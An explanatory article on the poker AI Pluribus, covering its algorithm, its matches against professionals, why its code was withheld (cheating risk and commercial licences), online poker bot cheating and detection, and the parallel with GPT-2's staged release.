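# Why the code of the poker AI Pluribus was not released

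## What Pluribus was and how well it played

In July 2019 Noam Brown of Facebook and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) announced Pluribus, a program that had beaten leading professionals at six-player poker. In *Science*, Brown and Sandholm (2019) described how the program worked but withheld its code, saying that people play poker for money and that the risk of release outweighed the benefits.

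Poker was an old test problem by then. The founding papers of game theory used it for their examples, and Sandholm's laboratory had worked on computer poker for more than 16 years. The same two researchers had built Pluribus's immediate predecessor, Libratus, which beat four professionals over 120,000 hands of the two-player game in 2017. In Scientific American's *Humans Fold*, Sandholm said he had never expected to see the same result at a full table in his lifetime.

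### The game

No-limit Texas hold'em is the most widely played form of poker. Each player gets two private cards. Before any betting, two players must put money into the pot, one the small blind and the other the big blind. These were $50 and $100 in the Pluribus matches. Players measure stakes and winnings in big blinds. There are four rounds of betting, and in each a player may fold (give up the hand), call (match the largest contribution so far) or raise (bet more, up to all their remaining chips). Three shared cards are dealt face up before the second round, and one more before each of the last two. If all but one player folds, that player wins the pot. Otherwise, it goes to the remaining player who can make the best five-card hand.

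Poker sites make their money from the rake, a fee they take from the pots. The rules in *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) include no rake, so the win rates below are before any such fee.

Hidden cards are one of two features that make poker hard for a computer. The value of a bet depends on which other hands the player would bet with, whereas a good chess move is good however often a player makes it. If a player bets only with the best possible hand, everyone else will fold. A program therefore has to work out a strategy for every hand it might be holding, balancing bluffs with strong hands, before it can decide how to play the one it has.

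The other difficulty is the number of players. Earlier programs beat top humans at two-player games by approximating a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does, provided the rules favour neither side. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to pick each option a third of the time, and nobody can beat that in the long run.

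An equilibrium strategy no longer offers this protection at a six-player table. No one knows an efficient way to compute an equilibrium for such games, and it is not clear that having one would help. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Every even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player computes one independently, their positions will almost certainly not be evenly spaced, and players may do badly even though each followed an equilibrium strategy. Brown and Sandholm therefore stopped aiming for any particular game-theoretic solution and set out to build a program that would consistently beat strong humans in practice.

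### How Pluribus worked

The first step was to simplify the game, a process called abstraction. The rules allow any whole-dollar bet between $100 and $10,000, but betting $200 differs little from betting $201, so Pluribus considered only one to 14 raise sizes at each decision. It also grouped similar combinations of private and shared cards. The last betting round has more than 2.4 billion strategically distinct combinations, which Pluribus sorted into 200 buckets for its advance calculation, treating all the combinations in a bucket alike.

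Pluribus then learned to play this smaller game using Monte Carlo counterfactual regret minimization. It played against copies of itself, starting from random play and using no records of human hands. On each round, the algorithm simulates a hand, picks one player, and works out how each alternative to that player's decisions would have turned out. It can do this because it has access to the strategy of every copy at the table. For each action it keeps a running total, called the regret, and adds to it the value of that action minus the average value of the player's current strategy. The player then chooses among the actions with positive regret in proportion to their totals.

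In an invented example, the pot holds 100 chips on the last round, an opponent bets 200, and the player can fold, call, or raise to 600. In the first simulated hand, the opponent is bluffing and will fold to a raise. In the second, the opponent has the better cards and will call a raise.

| | Fold | Call | Raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy in hand 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Value of each action in hand 1 | 0 | +300 | +300 |
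| Regret after hand 1 | −200 | +100 | +100 |
| Strategy in hand 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Value of each action in hand 2 | 0 | −200 | −600 |
| Regret after hand 2 | +200 | +300 | −100 |
| Strategy in hand 3 | 40% | 60% | 0 |

In the first hand, the starting strategy wins 200 chips on average. Folding would have been 200 worse, and calling or raising 100 better. In the second hand, the revised strategy loses 400 on average. Folding would have been 400 better, calling 200 better and raising 200 worse. After two hands, the player calls more than half the time, sometimes folds and no longer raises. Over a very large number of hands, these adjustments settle into a mix of actions that is hard to exploit. The average strategy provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but there is no such proof for six players. Brown and Sandholm also gave less weight to the early, nearly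 random rounds of learning, which they suspect made learning about three times faster.

This produced the blueprint strategy, a coarse plan for the whole game. Pluribus played directly from the blueprint only in the first betting round, where the number of possible situations is small. From the second round on, it searched in real time to find a finer strategy for the current situation.

The kind of search that chess programs use fails in poker. A chess program looks some moves ahead, stops, and assigns the position a fixed value. In poker, the value of the position where the search stops depends on how the opponents will respond to the strategy the search chooses. For example, if a rock-paper-scissors program treats its opponent's strategy as fixed at playing each move equally often, it will rate "always rock" as highly as any other strategy, even though the opponent could beat it by switching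 to paper.

Libratus avoided the problem by searching only when it could calculate all the way to the end of the hand, which takes too much computation with several players. Pluribus stopped earlier when it had to. With more than two players in the hand on the second betting round, it looked ahead no further than the start of the third round or the second raise. From that point, every remaining player in the calculation, Pluribus included, could choose among four ways of playing out the hand: the blueprint, and three variants of it biased towards folding, calling or raising. To make a variant, Pluribus multiplied the probability of the favoured action by five and rescaled the rest. Where the blueprint folds 20 per cent of the time, calls 50 and raises 30, the folding variant folds about 56 per cent of the time. Because simulated opponents could switch among these continuations, an unbalanced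 strategy scored worse in the calculation. Brown and Sandholm consider this depth-limited search the advance that made six-player poker possible, and estimate that it cut the computing needed by a factor of at least 100,000.

The search also needs an estimate of the other players' cards. Pluribus began each hand by treating all 1,326 possible pairs of private cards as equally likely for every player, then revised the odds as the betting went on, assuming that its opponents played as it would have. They did not, and this kind of search carries no guarantee against exploitation even in the two-player game. Years later, in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*, Li and Huang (2026) proved the first conditional guarantee for real-time search with three or more independent players. In their tests on two miniature three-player poker games, search without their check left at least one player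 with noticeably more to gain by deviating in 12 per cent of cases in one game and 80 per cent in the other. It is uncertain how far these findings carry over to full hold'em, and the only evidence of Pluribus's strength was its results.

Computing the blueprint took 8 days on a single 64-core server, or 12,400 core hours, and less than 512 GB of memory. Brown and Sandholm put the price at about $144 at the cloud rates of the time, which is relevant to who could have run a released copy. During play, Pluribus used two ordinary processors, no graphics chips and under 128 GB of memory, and took about 20 seconds per hand against copies of itself. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019) reports that Libratus used around 15 million core hours for the corresponding computation and 1,400 cores during play, compared with 28 cores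 for Pluribus during play.

### The two experiments

In the first experiment, one copy of Pluribus played against five professionals at a time, drawn from a pool of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker. They played 10,000 hands over 12 days. The humans used aliases so that they could track one another's habits without knowing who was who, and they knew which player was the program. They had no time limit and could not use software for help. Brown and Sandholm divided $50,000 among them according to results, paying each player between $0.40 and $1.60 a hand.

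Pluribus won 48 mbb/game, or 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Facebook AI (2019) wrote that if each chip were worth a dollar, Pluribus would have won about $5 a hand and $1,000 an hour, more than professionals usually expect to make even at tables that include amateurs.

Luck affects winnings more than skill does over a few thousand hands of poker, so Brown and Sandholm calculated these figures with AIVAT, a method that adjusts the chips won to remove part of the luck without favouring either side. For example, if Pluribus bets half the time and checks (declines to bet) half the time in some position, and it values the bet at 100 chips and the check at 40, the average value is 70. If it bets and ends the hand 500 chips up, AIVAT subtracts 100, adds 70 and records 470. If it had checked, AIVAT would have added 30 to the result. These corrections average to zero even if the estimates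 are poor, but better estimates remove more of the luck. AIVAT corrects for the deal of the cards in the same way, but not for the humans' decisions, because nobody knows how likely they were to act differently. AIVAT cut the variance by a factor of about nine.

The result was still noisy. The standard error on the 48 mbb/game was 25, which puts the 95 per cent interval at roughly −1 to 97. Brown and Sandholm used a one-tailed test, which tests only whether the true win rate is above zero, and obtained p = 0.028 (Facebook AI gave 0.021). On a two-tailed test the result would narrowly miss the usual threshold. The players played 13 more hands than planned, and including them would have raised the average from 47.7 to 50.9, which shows how much a few pots can matter. Pluribus was probably a winning player against these opponents, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain.

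The second experiment put one human against five copies of Pluribus. Chris Ferguson, a former world champion, and Darren Elias, who holds the record for most World Poker Tour titles, each played 5,000 hands. The copies could not conspire, since the program follows a fixed strategy and has no information about who its opponents are. Pluribus won by 32 mbb/game with a standard error of 15 (p = 0.014), a smaller margin than in the first experiment but a statistically more certain one. Individually, Elias lost 40 mbb/game and Ferguson lost 25, though Ferguson's loss could have been due to chance. Linus Loeliger, whom many regard as the best player in the world at this form of the game, also played 5,000 hands, but too late to be included in the paper. Facebook AI reported that he lost 5 mbb/game with a standard error of 10, which is statistically indistinguishable from breaking even.

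The test conditions were also limited. Every player's stack was reset to 100 big blinds, the standard buy-in, at the start of each hand. This made each hand a separate sample, but it meant that Pluribus was not tested with the deep and short stacks that build up in a real session or a tournament. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) notes that most people at a six-player table fold early, so many hands come down to two players after the first betting round, and it is unclear how such programs would fare if everyone stayed in. But early folding is part of good play, so a program that wins when most players fold early has still won at six-player poker as people play it.

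### Poker programs since 2019

Strong poker programs for more than two players are now sold commercially. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) describes the proprietary agent behind GTO Wizard, a training service for poker players. The agent handles two-player and multiplayer games, varying stack sizes, rake and tournament formats. In 2022 it beat Slumbot, winner of the last Annual Computer Poker Competition, by 194 mbb/game over 150,000 hands of the two-player game. This result does not allow a direct comparison with Pluribus, because it came against Slumbot, the strongest opponent then available to the public.

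Researchers now also test general-purpose language models at poker. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Game Arena*, ran a tournament of 900,000 two-player hands among such models, and Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, included the two-player game among the ten in a standing league. Both contests rank the models against one another. In March 2026, Provost and colleagues tested language models against GTO Wizard's specialist program, and all of them lost. The best lost by 160 mbb/game, whereas GPT-4, released three years earlier, had lost by 1,362. Two months later Li, Wang and Huang (2026), in *PokerSkill*, found that the newer GPT-5.5 lost by 132 mbb/game unaided and by 57 when a program gave it advice written by expert players for each situation.

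## What was withheld, what was published, and the reasons given

Brown and Sandholm did not release Pluribus's code or the blueprint strategy it had produced. In July 2019, Brown answered questions on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, where one reader asked for either the code or a public look-up of the strategy. The University of Alberta had put such a look-up online for Cepheus, its program for two-player limit hold'em, which has fixed bet sizes. Brown's reply, quoted by the pseudonymous writer gwern in *Pluribus*, a Reddit post about the paper, was that he did not think the poker world "would be happy with us if we did that". He said professionals had largely stopped playing the two-player limit game, while six-player no-limit hold'em was very popular. Another reader asked to play against the program online, and Brown said there were no plans to allow it.

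A cheat with the code could have computed a blueprint strategy for about $144 and then run the full program. The blueprint alone would have been enough only for the first betting round.

### What came out

| Part of Pluribus | Published | Kept back |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play that produced the blueprint | Pseudocode, with most settings | The program and the finished blueprint |
| Real-time search | Pseudocode for the outer loop, and a description of the rest | The program |
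| Grouping of similar cards | The method and the number of groups | The groups themselves |
| Raise sizes in the blueprint | Exact sizes for the last two betting rounds | Exact sizes for the first two |
| Matches against professionals | Records of hands, and each player's results under an alias | Which professional had which alias |

The supplement to Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019) contains most of the pseudocode, a step-by-step description of an algorithm that a programmer must still turn into a working program. The pseudocode for the self-play is close to complete, and Brown and Sandholm included the numbers they used. For the first 400 minutes, the program gave less weight to early play by multiplying all its regrets by n/(n + 1) every ten minutes, where n is the number of ten-minute intervals so far. The multiplier was 1/2 after ten minutes and 2/3 after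 twenty. By the end of that period, the first ten minutes of play counted for one fortieth as much as the last ten. They also described how the program stored its regrets as four-byte integers to save memory.

The pseudocode omits some of the design. After the first 200 minutes, the program ignored very bad actions, those with a regret below −300 million, in 95 per cent of its training iterations. Brown and Sandholm explained only in the text that they made exceptions for actions on the last betting round and actions that end the hand immediately.

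The pseudocode for real-time search has a larger gap. It shows when Pluribus starts a new search and what it does with the result, but the search appears only as one command, "Search". To write that part, a programmer would need several pages of description and some earlier papers, including one on the faster algorithm that Pluribus used for smaller calculations. Another gap is the raise sizes, which Brown and Sandholm chose by hand, based on what earlier versions of the program had tended to use. This gap probably matters less, since Brown wrote on Hacker News that the exact sizes made little difference as long as there were enough of them.

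The finished program also reflected a good deal of testing that no description could pass on. In an answer that gwern collected, Brown singled out debugging as a difficulty, because the luck in the game meant it took a very long time to tell whether one version was better than another. gwern also quoted a press report in which Darren Elias, one of the professionals, said that an early version had holes in its play and bluffed too often. The researchers changed and retrained it after suggestions from Elias and other players. Without the code, anyone rebuilding Pluribus would have had to repeat this work, probably with no professionals to test against.

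The supplement came with a zipped data file of hands from the matches. Poker players could study the hands for ideas, but they were of little use for copying the program, because Pluribus encountered 413,507,309 different sequences of bets during training and the main experiment lasted only 10,000 hands.

### The reason in the paper and in interviews

Brown and Sandholm gave their reason in one sentence of the data and materials statement at the end of the *Science* paper: "Because poker is played commercially, the risk associated with releasing the code outweighs the ..." They said they were including pseudocode to aid reproducibility. They did not say who might be harmed, how badly, or which benefits they had weighed against the risk, and the body of the paper does not discuss misuse. Facebook AI's announcement, published the same day, did not mention the decision.

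Brown told Business Insider that the researchers had withheld the code "in part because of the potential impact on the poker community". He added that similar software could probably run on an iPhone with only a mild loss of performance, so almost any player could have used a released version. He made a stronger remark to MIT Technology Review, which Smithsonian Magazine quoted: "It could be very dangerous for the poker community." On Hacker News, he again said that the possible harm to online poker was part of the reason. Asked about cheating, he replied that the researchers were not out to kill poker and that the popular sites had sophisticated defences against bots, though he accepted that this was an arms race.

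These remarks are consistent and show that the worry was about people using the program in online games for money. None includes an estimate of the damage. Brown twice said "in part" without naming the other part.

The researchers' aims may have made the decision easier. Brown wrote on Hacker News that the project was about advancing AI, not making a poker bot, and Facebook AI described Pluribus as a research tool that used poker only as a benchmark. On this view, most of the scientific value was in the method, which they published. When a reader asked for the parts of the code that had nothing to do with AI, Brown pointed to another programmer's public implementation of a related algorithm and said he hoped for more.

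Some readers of the Hacker News session were not persuaded, and one argued that a result without code was poorly suited to a scientific paper. The objection has some merit. Anyone can add up the chips won in the published hands, but the win rates in the paper depend on AIVAT, the method for removing luck, which uses Pluribus's strategy for every hand it might have held. Only someone with the program or its strategy could repeat that calculation in full.

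Another reader argued that somebody would release such a program sooner or later. This reader wrote that the top high-stakes players had already paid for private solvers, programs that compute near-optimal play for study, so publishing the code would have helped players who could not afford one. This argument concerns fairness among people who study the game and does not address the worry that people would run the program while they play. The same code would have served both purposes, and Brown and Sandholm could not have released it only for study.

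### The licences

Brown and Sandholm may also have had a financial reason to keep the code private. In the paper's statement on competing interests, they disclosed that they both had an ownership interest in two companies, Strategic Machine and Strategy Robot. These companies held an exclusive licence to earlier game-solving code from Sandholm's laboratory at CMU, and that code made up most of Pluribus.

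According to Facebook AI, Sandholm had founded both Strategy Robot, which was applying the technology to defence and intelligence, and Strategic Machine, which was applying it to poker, gaming, business and medicine. The rest of Pluribus was poker-specific code that CMU and Facebook had written together for the study. Facebook AI said this code would not be used in defence applications, but did not say whether Strategic Machine could use it for poker.

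An exclusive licence normally prevents the owner of the code from giving the same rights to anyone else. The terms of these licences are not public, but Brown and Sandholm would probably have needed the companies' agreement to publish the whole program. A free version would also have competed with a business in which both had a stake. They therefore had legal and commercial reasons to withhold the code, apart from any concern about cheating, and these could be the other reasons implied by Brown's "in part".

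Brown and Sandholm disclosed the licences as a competing interest and gave the risk to poker as their reason for withholding the code. Neither of them linked the licences to that decision in any of the statements above. The licences would not fully explain what they did, either. Brown's answer about the poker world also covered the computed strategy, which a licence for the laboratory's software need not cover. The detailed pseudocode would also have been useful to Strategic Machine's competitors, although *Science* would hardly have accepted a paper that kept the method secret. The commercial interest and the risk to poker both favoured withholding the code, so it is impossible to tell from the decision alone how much weight each had.

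Brown also told Fortune (2019) that neither he nor Facebook had any immediate intention of commercialising the technology. This is compatible with the disclosure in *Science*, but it could mislead someone who read only the interview, because a company that Brown partly owned was already applying the underlying technology to poker.

Although Pluribus's code was withheld from the public, the two companies outside the research team had most of it, because they had the laboratory's earlier code. Neither the paper nor Facebook's announcement mentions a rule on whether people with access to Pluribus could use it to play for money.

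### What the press got wrong

Brown and Sandholm published the algorithm in considerable detail but withheld the working program. Some reports overstated the secrecy, including Smithsonian Magazine, which wrote that the algorithm would remain "largely under wraps". The difference matters for judging the decision, because withholding the program mainly stopped people who could not or would not write their own, whereas keeping the algorithm secret would have stopped everyone.

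The Decoder's *Why Facebook's poker AI is a big step for artificial intelligence* reports that Facebook decided not to publish the AI for fear that players would use it to "empty online casinos". A poker bot cannot do this directly, because players at a poker site compete for each other's money and the site collects its rake whoever wins. Brown spoke of danger to the poker community. A bot would take money from the other players at the table, and the site would suffer if they then left.

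Business Insider also wrote of "Facebook's decision to keep the code private", although it credited both Facebook and CMU with the research. In its summary, it said Facebook believed the bot could erode trust in online poker. But in the article itself, this is the reporter's own prediction, and Brown is not quoted saying it.

There is no good reason to describe the decision not to release the code as Facebook's alone. Facebook had a part in it, since Brown worked there and spoke to reporters about it. Facebook also paid the professionals who played against Pluribus. But the statement in *Science* came from both Brown and Sandholm, and Sandholm listed no affiliation with Facebook. Most of the code came from Sandholm's laboratory at CMU, where Brown was finishing a doctorate. The US National Science Foundation and the Army Research Office funded CMU's side of the research, and Brown and Sandholm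 computed the blueprint on a machine at the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center. How the two institutions reached the decision is not public.

### The same choice with ReBeL

Brown faced a similar decision in 2020, when he and three Facebook colleagues, Anton Bakhtin, Adam Lerer and Qucheng Gong, published a program called ReBeL. It played two-player no-limit hold'em and, like Pluribus, combined self-play with search. In their paper, *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, they wrote that the most immediate risk of the work was cheating in games such as poker.

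They also explained why ReBeL might make cheating easier. Earlier poker programs were generally built for particular chip counts or bet sizes, and retraining them for others took too much computation to do during a game. ReBeL could find a strategy for any number of chips and any bet size in seconds. A cheat in a real game needs this flexibility because chip counts change from hand to hand and opponents can choose their bet sizes. The four researchers wrote that this was part of the reason they would not release the poker code.

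The researchers did release a working version for Liar's Dice, a bluffing game in which players bid on dice that they cannot all see. People play it less competitively than poker, so a strong program could do less harm. The researchers added that this version was easier to understand and that the game's size was easy to change, which made it more suitable for research. Other scientists could therefore run and test the algorithm, which they could not do with the pseudocode for Pluribus.

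Sandholm did not co-write the ReBeL paper, yet Brown and his new colleagues gave much the same reason for withholding the poker code. This makes it more likely that the concern about poker was sincere in 2019 too, though the licences may also have been a reason for withholding the Pluribus code. They might have prevented a similar compromise for Pluribus, because most of its code was general game-solving software from Sandholm's laboratory, and a version for a harmless game would probably have contained much of the same licensed code.

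## What a released bot could have done to online poker, and what has happened since

Brown did not explain in these interviews how a release would harm the poker community, but the likely course is that someone obtains the code, adapts it to a real poker site and plays there unnoticed, winning money from the other players until the honest ones leave. Computing was cheap enough to make this plausible. The blueprint cost about $144 to compute, and Brown thought similar software could run on an iPhone. The other steps were harder than those facts suggest.

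### From the code to a real table

*AI Poker Bots*, an article by Patrickson for a website that earns commission from poker sites, divides a bot's work into three steps: reading the cards, chips and bets, often from the screen; deciding what to do; and clicking the buttons. Pluribus did only the deciding. A cheat would have had to write code for the other two steps for a particular site and revise it whenever the site changed its software.

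The fixed starting stacks were another obstacle, because the blueprint covered only hands in which every player starts with 100 big blinds. A cheat could have computed more blueprints, but if each of six players can have a short, standard or deep stack, there are 3⁶ = 729 combinations, which would cost about $105,000 at $144 each. A good programmer could have merged many of these cases, and real-time search might have corrected some of the mismatch between the blueprint's stacks and the actual ones.

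The program also had to act within the time limit that poker sites set for each decision. Pluribus averaged about 20 seconds a hand, but a single slow search could have exceeded the limit and lost a large pot.

An experienced programmer could probably have solved all of these problems. Once one had, they could have passed the finished bot to people without those skills.

### What the bot could have won

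Pluribus won 48 mbb/game against the professionals. The humans played about 180 hands an hour when they had four tables open, as Brown and Sandholm report in the supplement. At that pace, a bot with the same win rate would earn the following before rake:

| Big blind | Winnings per hand | Winnings per hour |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $4.80 | $864 |
| $10 | $0.48 | $86.40 |
| $1 | $0.048 | $8.64 |

Because the win rate is uncertain, the 95 per cent interval for hourly winnings at the $100 big blind runs from a loss of about $18 to a gain of about $1,750.

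Rake matters most at low stakes. Suppose pots in the $1 game average $10 and the site keeps 5 per cent. The rake would be 50 cents a hand, or about 8 cents per player at a six-player table, so a bot that wins 4.8 cents a hand before rake would lose money. Sites usually cap the rake, so it is a much smaller share of the pots at high stakes.

Pluribus might have done better or worse against the public than it did against professionals. Amateurs make more mistakes, so a sound strategy should win more from them, perhaps enough to cover the rake. But Pluribus did not adjust to its opponents. Its calculations assumed that they played as it would have, which is probably less accurate for beginners than for professionals. The professionals also had only 10,000 hands to find its weaknesses, whereas anyone could have studied a released copy for as long as they liked.

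High-stakes tables are few and the regulars there study one another, so a cheat would more likely have run many copies of the bot at lower stakes. A bot ring exposed by a data leak in 2020 seems to have made its money through volume. SEON, a company that sells fraud detection, reports in *Worried a poker bot farm is hiding on your iGaming site?* that a fraction of the ring's operations targeted 50 sites and won $3 million over 60,000 sessions, an average of $50 a session.

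### Who would have lost

The ring also earned $675,000 in rakeback, a partial refund of rake that sites give to regular customers, so the sites must have collected more than that from the bots. The $3 million came from other players. A bot that plays thousands of hands raises a site's income at first.

Some online poker clubs have even invited bots to play because customers who find empty tables go elsewhere, according to Bloomberg's *The Geniuses Who Invented the World's Best Poker Bots* (2024), a podcast about an investigation by the reporter Kit Chellel. Chellel estimated that the sites take in about $3 billion a year from online poker, on bets of $100 billion or more.

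The danger to a site comes later, if customers leave. Newser's *Bots Threaten the Future of Online Poker* (2024) quotes Chellel explaining that professionals live off the money hobbyists lose, and that the site takes its rake from the same games. If the hobbyists tire of losing and leave, both the professionals and the site lose their income.

Merely suspecting that opponents are bots can drive people away from online poker. Players normally see only a pseudonym and a cartoon avatar, according to the extract from Chellel's article in Longreads' *The Russian Bot Army That Conquered Online Poker* (2024). About a decade before that article, a Russian professional known as Feruell lost some $20,000 in a few hundred hands to a rival he considered a much weaker player. He suspected a bot but had no way to check. If Brown and Sandholm had released a program known to beat professionals, every player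 on a losing run would have had a new reason to suspect a bot.

### How sites look for bots

Some of the evidence comes from the player's computer. Patrickson reports that Americas Cardroom regularly updates its software to disrupt bots that read the screen, and that PokerStars said monitoring mouse clicks had helped it catch fully automated bots. Patrickson's *GGPoker Third-Party Software Ban* reports that in October 2026 GGPoker told its customers to close all other poker software before opening its own. GGPoker also introduced optional security features, including one that checks what else is running.

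Bots can also be detected from the hands they play. A hundred accounts running the same program will make the same choices with the same frequencies, whereas people differ in how they play. A good strategy mixes its actions at random, so one hand proves very little, but the pattern becomes clear over many thousands of hands.

In a case from October 2026, an anonymous analyst examined three months of tournaments on QQPK, a site that serves mostly Asian markets, and concluded that bots had played about 17.5 million of 24 million player-hands, or 73 per cent. Mullan (2026) reports in *QQPK Poker Bot Claims* that the analyst published a list of 11,469 suspect accounts, hundreds of which had names built on identical templates. When the analyst ran the same filters over a PokerStars database of similar size, they matched nobody. Much looser filters matched three players, all of whom looked like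 ordinary amateurs.

Nobody has independently verified these figures, but QQPK has not denied that there were bots. It banned 724 accounts after players on a poker forum flagged 2,587, and promised $300,000 in compensation.

The claim that modern poker bots are undetectable is therefore too strong. An outsider apparently found thousands of them using only hand records, and the PokerStars test suggests that the method rarely flags humans as bots. The test does not show that PokerStars has no bots, since filters that fit one operator's programs could miss another's. The known cases also include only bots that somebody noticed. The 2020 ring had targeted 50 sites and was exposed only by a leak.

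Pluribus might have been easier to recognise than most bots. Business Insider noted that it made "donk bets" far more often than professionals do. A donk bet is a bet that opens a betting round, made by a player who ended the previous round with a call. Poker players traditionally considered it a mistake. Releasing the code would have helped poker sites as well as cheats, because a site could have run the program on a suspect's hands and compared its decisions with the suspect's, although a cheat who altered the strategy would have weakened the comparison.

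Poker sites also tend to detect bots only after players have lost money to them. A representative of WPT Global, another poker site, confirmed that the site had banned bots and said that refunds typically took three months or more, according to Poker Academy's *WPT Global Poker Bot Controversy*.

### Bots before Pluribus

Cheats had been using bots for well over a decade by 2019. Kushner's *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're a Bot* profiles the maker of WinHoldEm, who sold his software openly on the web in the 2000s. The basic version, which only analysed hands, cost $25, and a fuller one cost $200. Patrickson mentions that by 2009 the developer Matt Mazur had run his own bot on PokerStars for nearly two years.

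According to Bloomberg, a group of Russian students were already making money from online poker when they built a program they called "the brain". In 2012 and 2013, they entered it in an international contest for poker programs, where it beat entries from Carnegie Mellon and the University of Alberta. At first they ran it with a few friends. Later they gave other people access for a share of the winnings, and poker players came to know the business as Bot Farm Corporation. Eventually they sold the program to anyone who would pay.

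A strong program was already on sale, which weakens the case that withholding Pluribus protected online poker. The program's exact strength is less clear. Bloomberg calls the bots unbeatable but gives no win rate, and the university programs that the brain defeated were, in Chellel's words, "a bit of a laughingstock" among top players. Pluribus had a measured result against elite professionals at a full table. Releasing it might have improved the bots in circulation, or it might have added little to what the best operators had already built.

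The founders of Bot Farm Corporation later started Deeplay, which develops bots for poker sites to run. They told Chellel that they now wanted to help save the game by matching players of similar ability. One of them argued that they had only worked within the game as they found it. Chellel expected them to add that somebody else would have made the bots if they had not, which is the usual argument against withholding code.

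### Cheating since 2019

Players can also cheat without a fully automatic bot by using real-time assistance, in which they make the moves themselves but take advice from software during the hand. Card Player's *New World Series Of Poker Ownership Could Ban Online Cheats* dates the first prominent case to September 2020, when former flatmates of the German player Fedor Kruse accused him of playing on one computer while running a solver on another.

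By then, solvers were standard study tools. In *ChatGPT is shockingly bad at poker*, Silver suggests that a skilled amateur who has learned some solver basics might now beat an elite player of 20 years ago. Because so many honest players use solvers, sites cannot simply treat owning one as an offence.

In 2023 GTO Wizard, the training service whose program is mentioned above, introduced a check that lets players find out whether anyone looked up a particular situation at the time of a suspicious hand. GGPoker blocked 31 accounts in early 2025 after consulting the company. The check works because GTO Wizard records what its customers look up. Nobody would have had such records for a released copy of Pluribus, because each user would have run it on their own machine. This is one of the better arguments for withholding the code even when comparable software is on sale.

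In a scandal that broke in September 2026, attackers used software on their victims' computers to see their private cards, which took no poker skill. *Superuser Scandal* (Richards, 2026) reports that the scheme went back two years and allegedly targeted around 30 high-stakes players, one of whom said he lost $60,000 in 15 minutes. One site banned a suspect account, confiscated $100,000 and refunded players. Losses may have reached $4 million, according to *Online Poker Cheating Scandal May Have Cost Players Up to $4M* (Conneller, 2026), and Americas Cardroom refused to refund players.

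Records of hands were useful here too. Mullan reports that a coach flagged the player at the centre of the scandal after reviewing 32,780 hands. PokerNews' *New Open-Source Superuser Detection Software Released to the Public* (2026) describes a free tool from AceGuardian that analyses hands for signs that a player can see hidden cards. GGPoker banned other poker software in response to the same kind of attack, but the ban also covers the tracking programs that outsiders use to collect hands. It may have protected customers but also made the site's games harder for outsiders to check.

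It is hard to tell whether honest players have left. Bloomberg describes them as leaving in droves but gives no numbers. Card Player's *Record numbers at the CoinPoker nosebleeds* (November 2026) described a particularly vibrant high-stakes scene at one site, but the number of hobbyists, who play for far less, could still have fallen. Bots have not ended online poker, but they may have made it smaller than it would otherwise be.

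### Attempts to rebuild Pluribus

Anyone could try to build a copy of Pluribus from the published pseudocode, and at least one programmer set out to do so for use on a real site. The GitHub project PokerBotAI/pluribus cites Brown and Sandholm's supplement and lists the site Bodog as its target. The plan included a solver on a rented 64-core server with 512 GB of memory, a program to read the table, and a browser extension to connect the two, all of which are marked as unfinished. The solver is a translation of someone else's version in another programming language, and its author had not tested the card library it relied on. The project has five recorded changes, no releases, and no reported results against any opponent.

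Free poker software is nevertheless easy to find. A list of public projects, *awesome poker ai*, includes a solver for study and a program that learns six-player no-limit hold'em partly through self-play. The list describes the six-player program's features and its popularity on GitHub, but gives no win rate against professionals or established programs. Building a six-player bot that beats good players is much harder than getting the code for one, and the public code does not show that anyone has done it.

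Private copies of Pluribus may be better than the weak public ones. A bot operator with a working version would have a strong reason to keep it secret, so the public projects are poor evidence of what the most capable cheats have. GTO Wizard's commercial program shows that a well-funded team can build a strong multiplayer agent.

AI is also reducing the skill needed to build a poker bot. *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, by Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues, tested language models by having them write poker bots, giving each model five rounds to improve its work, and entering the bots in a six-player tournament. Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from 2025, wrote the best one. The bots played only one another, so the ranking does not show how they would do against people. But the models wrote working six-player bots, which would have taken a competent programmer in 2019.

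According to unconfirmed reports, Brown himself also published a poker solver written by AI in early 2026. Even if he did, that would not show he had changed his mind about Pluribus, because free solvers already existed and another would help cheats much less than releasing a tested six-player program would have in 2019.

### Whether withholding the code helped

The argument against withholding the code is that the people best placed to misuse Pluribus were also the most able to build its strategy from the pseudocode. They already ran bots and knew how to connect them to poker sites, so they could have put a stronger strategy into an existing system with little extra work. Withholding the code probably delayed them and raised their costs but did not stop them.

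A defender of the decision can reply that many people would run a free program that works, but far fewer would spend months building one. The person behind the GitHub project, for example, had the method and the motive but did not finish it. A single failure is weak evidence, but it fits Brown's remark about how slow the debugging was.

Delaying a bot can be useful even if its arrival is inevitable, because defences improve in the meantime. GTO Wizard's check and GGPoker's latest security features did not exist in 2019, and a bot that arrives after such measures does less damage than one that arrives before them. This depends on the sites using the time, which they have done unevenly. At QQPK, players and an outside analyst, rather than the site, exposed the scale of the problem.

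None of the reports of cheating described here links a bot to Pluribus. This could be because withholding the code worked or because cheats did not need it. For professional operators, the second explanation is at least as likely, given the history of bots before 2019. Withholding the code probably prevented some cheating by amateurs, who would have depended on a finished program, but nobody can say how much.

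## The case as a precedent for withholding AI

In February 2019, five months before Pluribus appeared, OpenAI started a public argument about whether AI researchers should publish everything they build. It announced GPT-2, a language model that had learned to predict the next word of a text from 8 million web pages and could write coherent paragraphs. Citing "concerns about malicious applications" in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI published only a paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code to run it. It withheld the dataset, the training code and the full model's weights, the 1.5 billion numbers set during training that anyone would need to run it.

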